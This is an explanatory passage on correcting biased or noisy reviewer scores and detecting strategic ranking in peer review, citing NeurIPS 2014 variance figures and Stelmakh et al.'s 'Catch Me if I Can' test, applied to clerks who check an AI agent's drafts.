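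The reason is easy to see with four drafts that two reviewers have scored out of 100.

| Draft | Correct score | Severe reviewer | Severe reviewer plus 10 | Careless reviewer | Careless reviewer plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| Average | 65 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

Adding 10 points fully corrects the severe reviewer's scores, while adding 5 corrects the careless reviewer's average but leaves her scores nearly useless. She gave the same score to A, the worst draft, and D, the best, so any correction based only on her scores will also rate them equally. Someone has to read the drafts again to tell them apart.

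A reviewer can also use too narrow or too wide a range of marks. A common model treats each score as a × quality + b, where a and b differ between reviewers. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) finds in simulations that subtracting each reviewer's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of her scores can reduce error significantly. This simple correction can also go wrong, since a reviewer who happened to receive only poor drafts will have a low average without being severe. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) shows when the true qualities can be recovered from overlapping reviews, but its exact result applies only if the scores contain no random error.

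*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) cites an analysis of review scores from NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference. Differences in reviewers' severity added 0.19 times as much variance as the papers' quality did, and the remaining noise added 1.01 times as much. On these figures, quality accounts for about 45% of the variance in a single score. Removing the differences in severity would raise this to only 50%, whereas averaging the scores of three independent reviewers, without any correction, would raise it to 71%.

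These methods require reviewers to give scores. If a clerk can only approve or reject drafts, her rejection of a nearly perfect draft looks the same as her rejection of a terrible one, and the firm can't calculate which rejections to reverse. The firm could instead ask her how likely each draft is to contain an error and set the cut-off for rejection itself.

Correcting a reviewer's scores by her average error also assumes that she treats all work alike. If she takes 10 points off the agent's drafts and none off her colleagues', and checks equal numbers of each, her average error is 5 points. Adding 5 points to every score would leave the agent's drafts 5 points too low and her colleagues' 5 points too high. The firm would need to estimate a separate correction for each source.

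Reviewers may change their behaviour if they learn about the correction. A clerk who wants the agent to fail could take off 20 points once she knows the firm adds 10. Exam boards that take two samples of an examiner's marking usually give no feedback after the first, because if she changed her standard halfway through, they could not scale all her marks by the same amount. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* mentions a related concern, that examiners told they are too severe may become too lenient.

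### Detecting strategic scoring

Reviewers can hide cheating from a check on average scores by lowering some scores and raising others. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, devised a test to detect such cheating in groups whose members rank each other's work. It relies on an honest reviewer submitting the same ranking whichever piece of work was her own.

The test compares where each reviewer's own work finishes under the ranking she submitted with where it would have finished on average if she had ranked the others at random, and adds up the differences across the group. It then repeats the calculation many times with authorship reassigned among the reviewers. If the real authorship gives the reviewers a better result than about 95% of the reassignments, the test flags that some of them took their own interests into account. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that it wrongly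 flags an honest group at most 5% of the time, provided that the work is assigned at random and reviewers' honest errors are unrelated to what they wrote themselves.

Stelmakh and colleagues tried their test on 55 students who played five rounds of a ranking game with instructions to cheat. In the first round, half of the cheats whose strategy the researchers could identify simply reversed the true order, which gave them no advantage on average. By the fourth, 96% were putting their closest competitors at the bottom. In the first four rounds, the test detected cheating in 57% to 100% of trials when it could use the correct rankings for comparison, but in only 1% to 17% without them. In the fifth round, where the students played against each other instead of honest computer players, it detected cheating in less than 10% of trials with or without the correct rankings. The researchers attribute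 this mainly to an unlucky assignment of work. Nearly everyone was cheating in these trials, so a few dishonest reviewers in an honest group would be harder to detect.

A firm could test whether clerks who check AI work are biased against an agent that threatens their jobs. Suppose it is trying out one agent that might replace its invoice team and another that might replace its payroll team. It could give clerks from both teams the same error-free drafts from both agents. If each team rejects more of the drafts from the agent that threatens its own jobs, the firm can reassign the clerks to the two teams at random on paper to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. With three clerks from each team, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 5% of the time.

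Even a gap larger than chance would produce wouldn't show whether clerks were acting from strategy or resentment, since they might be angriest at the agent that threatens them. They might also apply stricter standards to the kind of work they know best. The test applies to the group, so a manager who acted on it would be accusing honest clerks along with the others.
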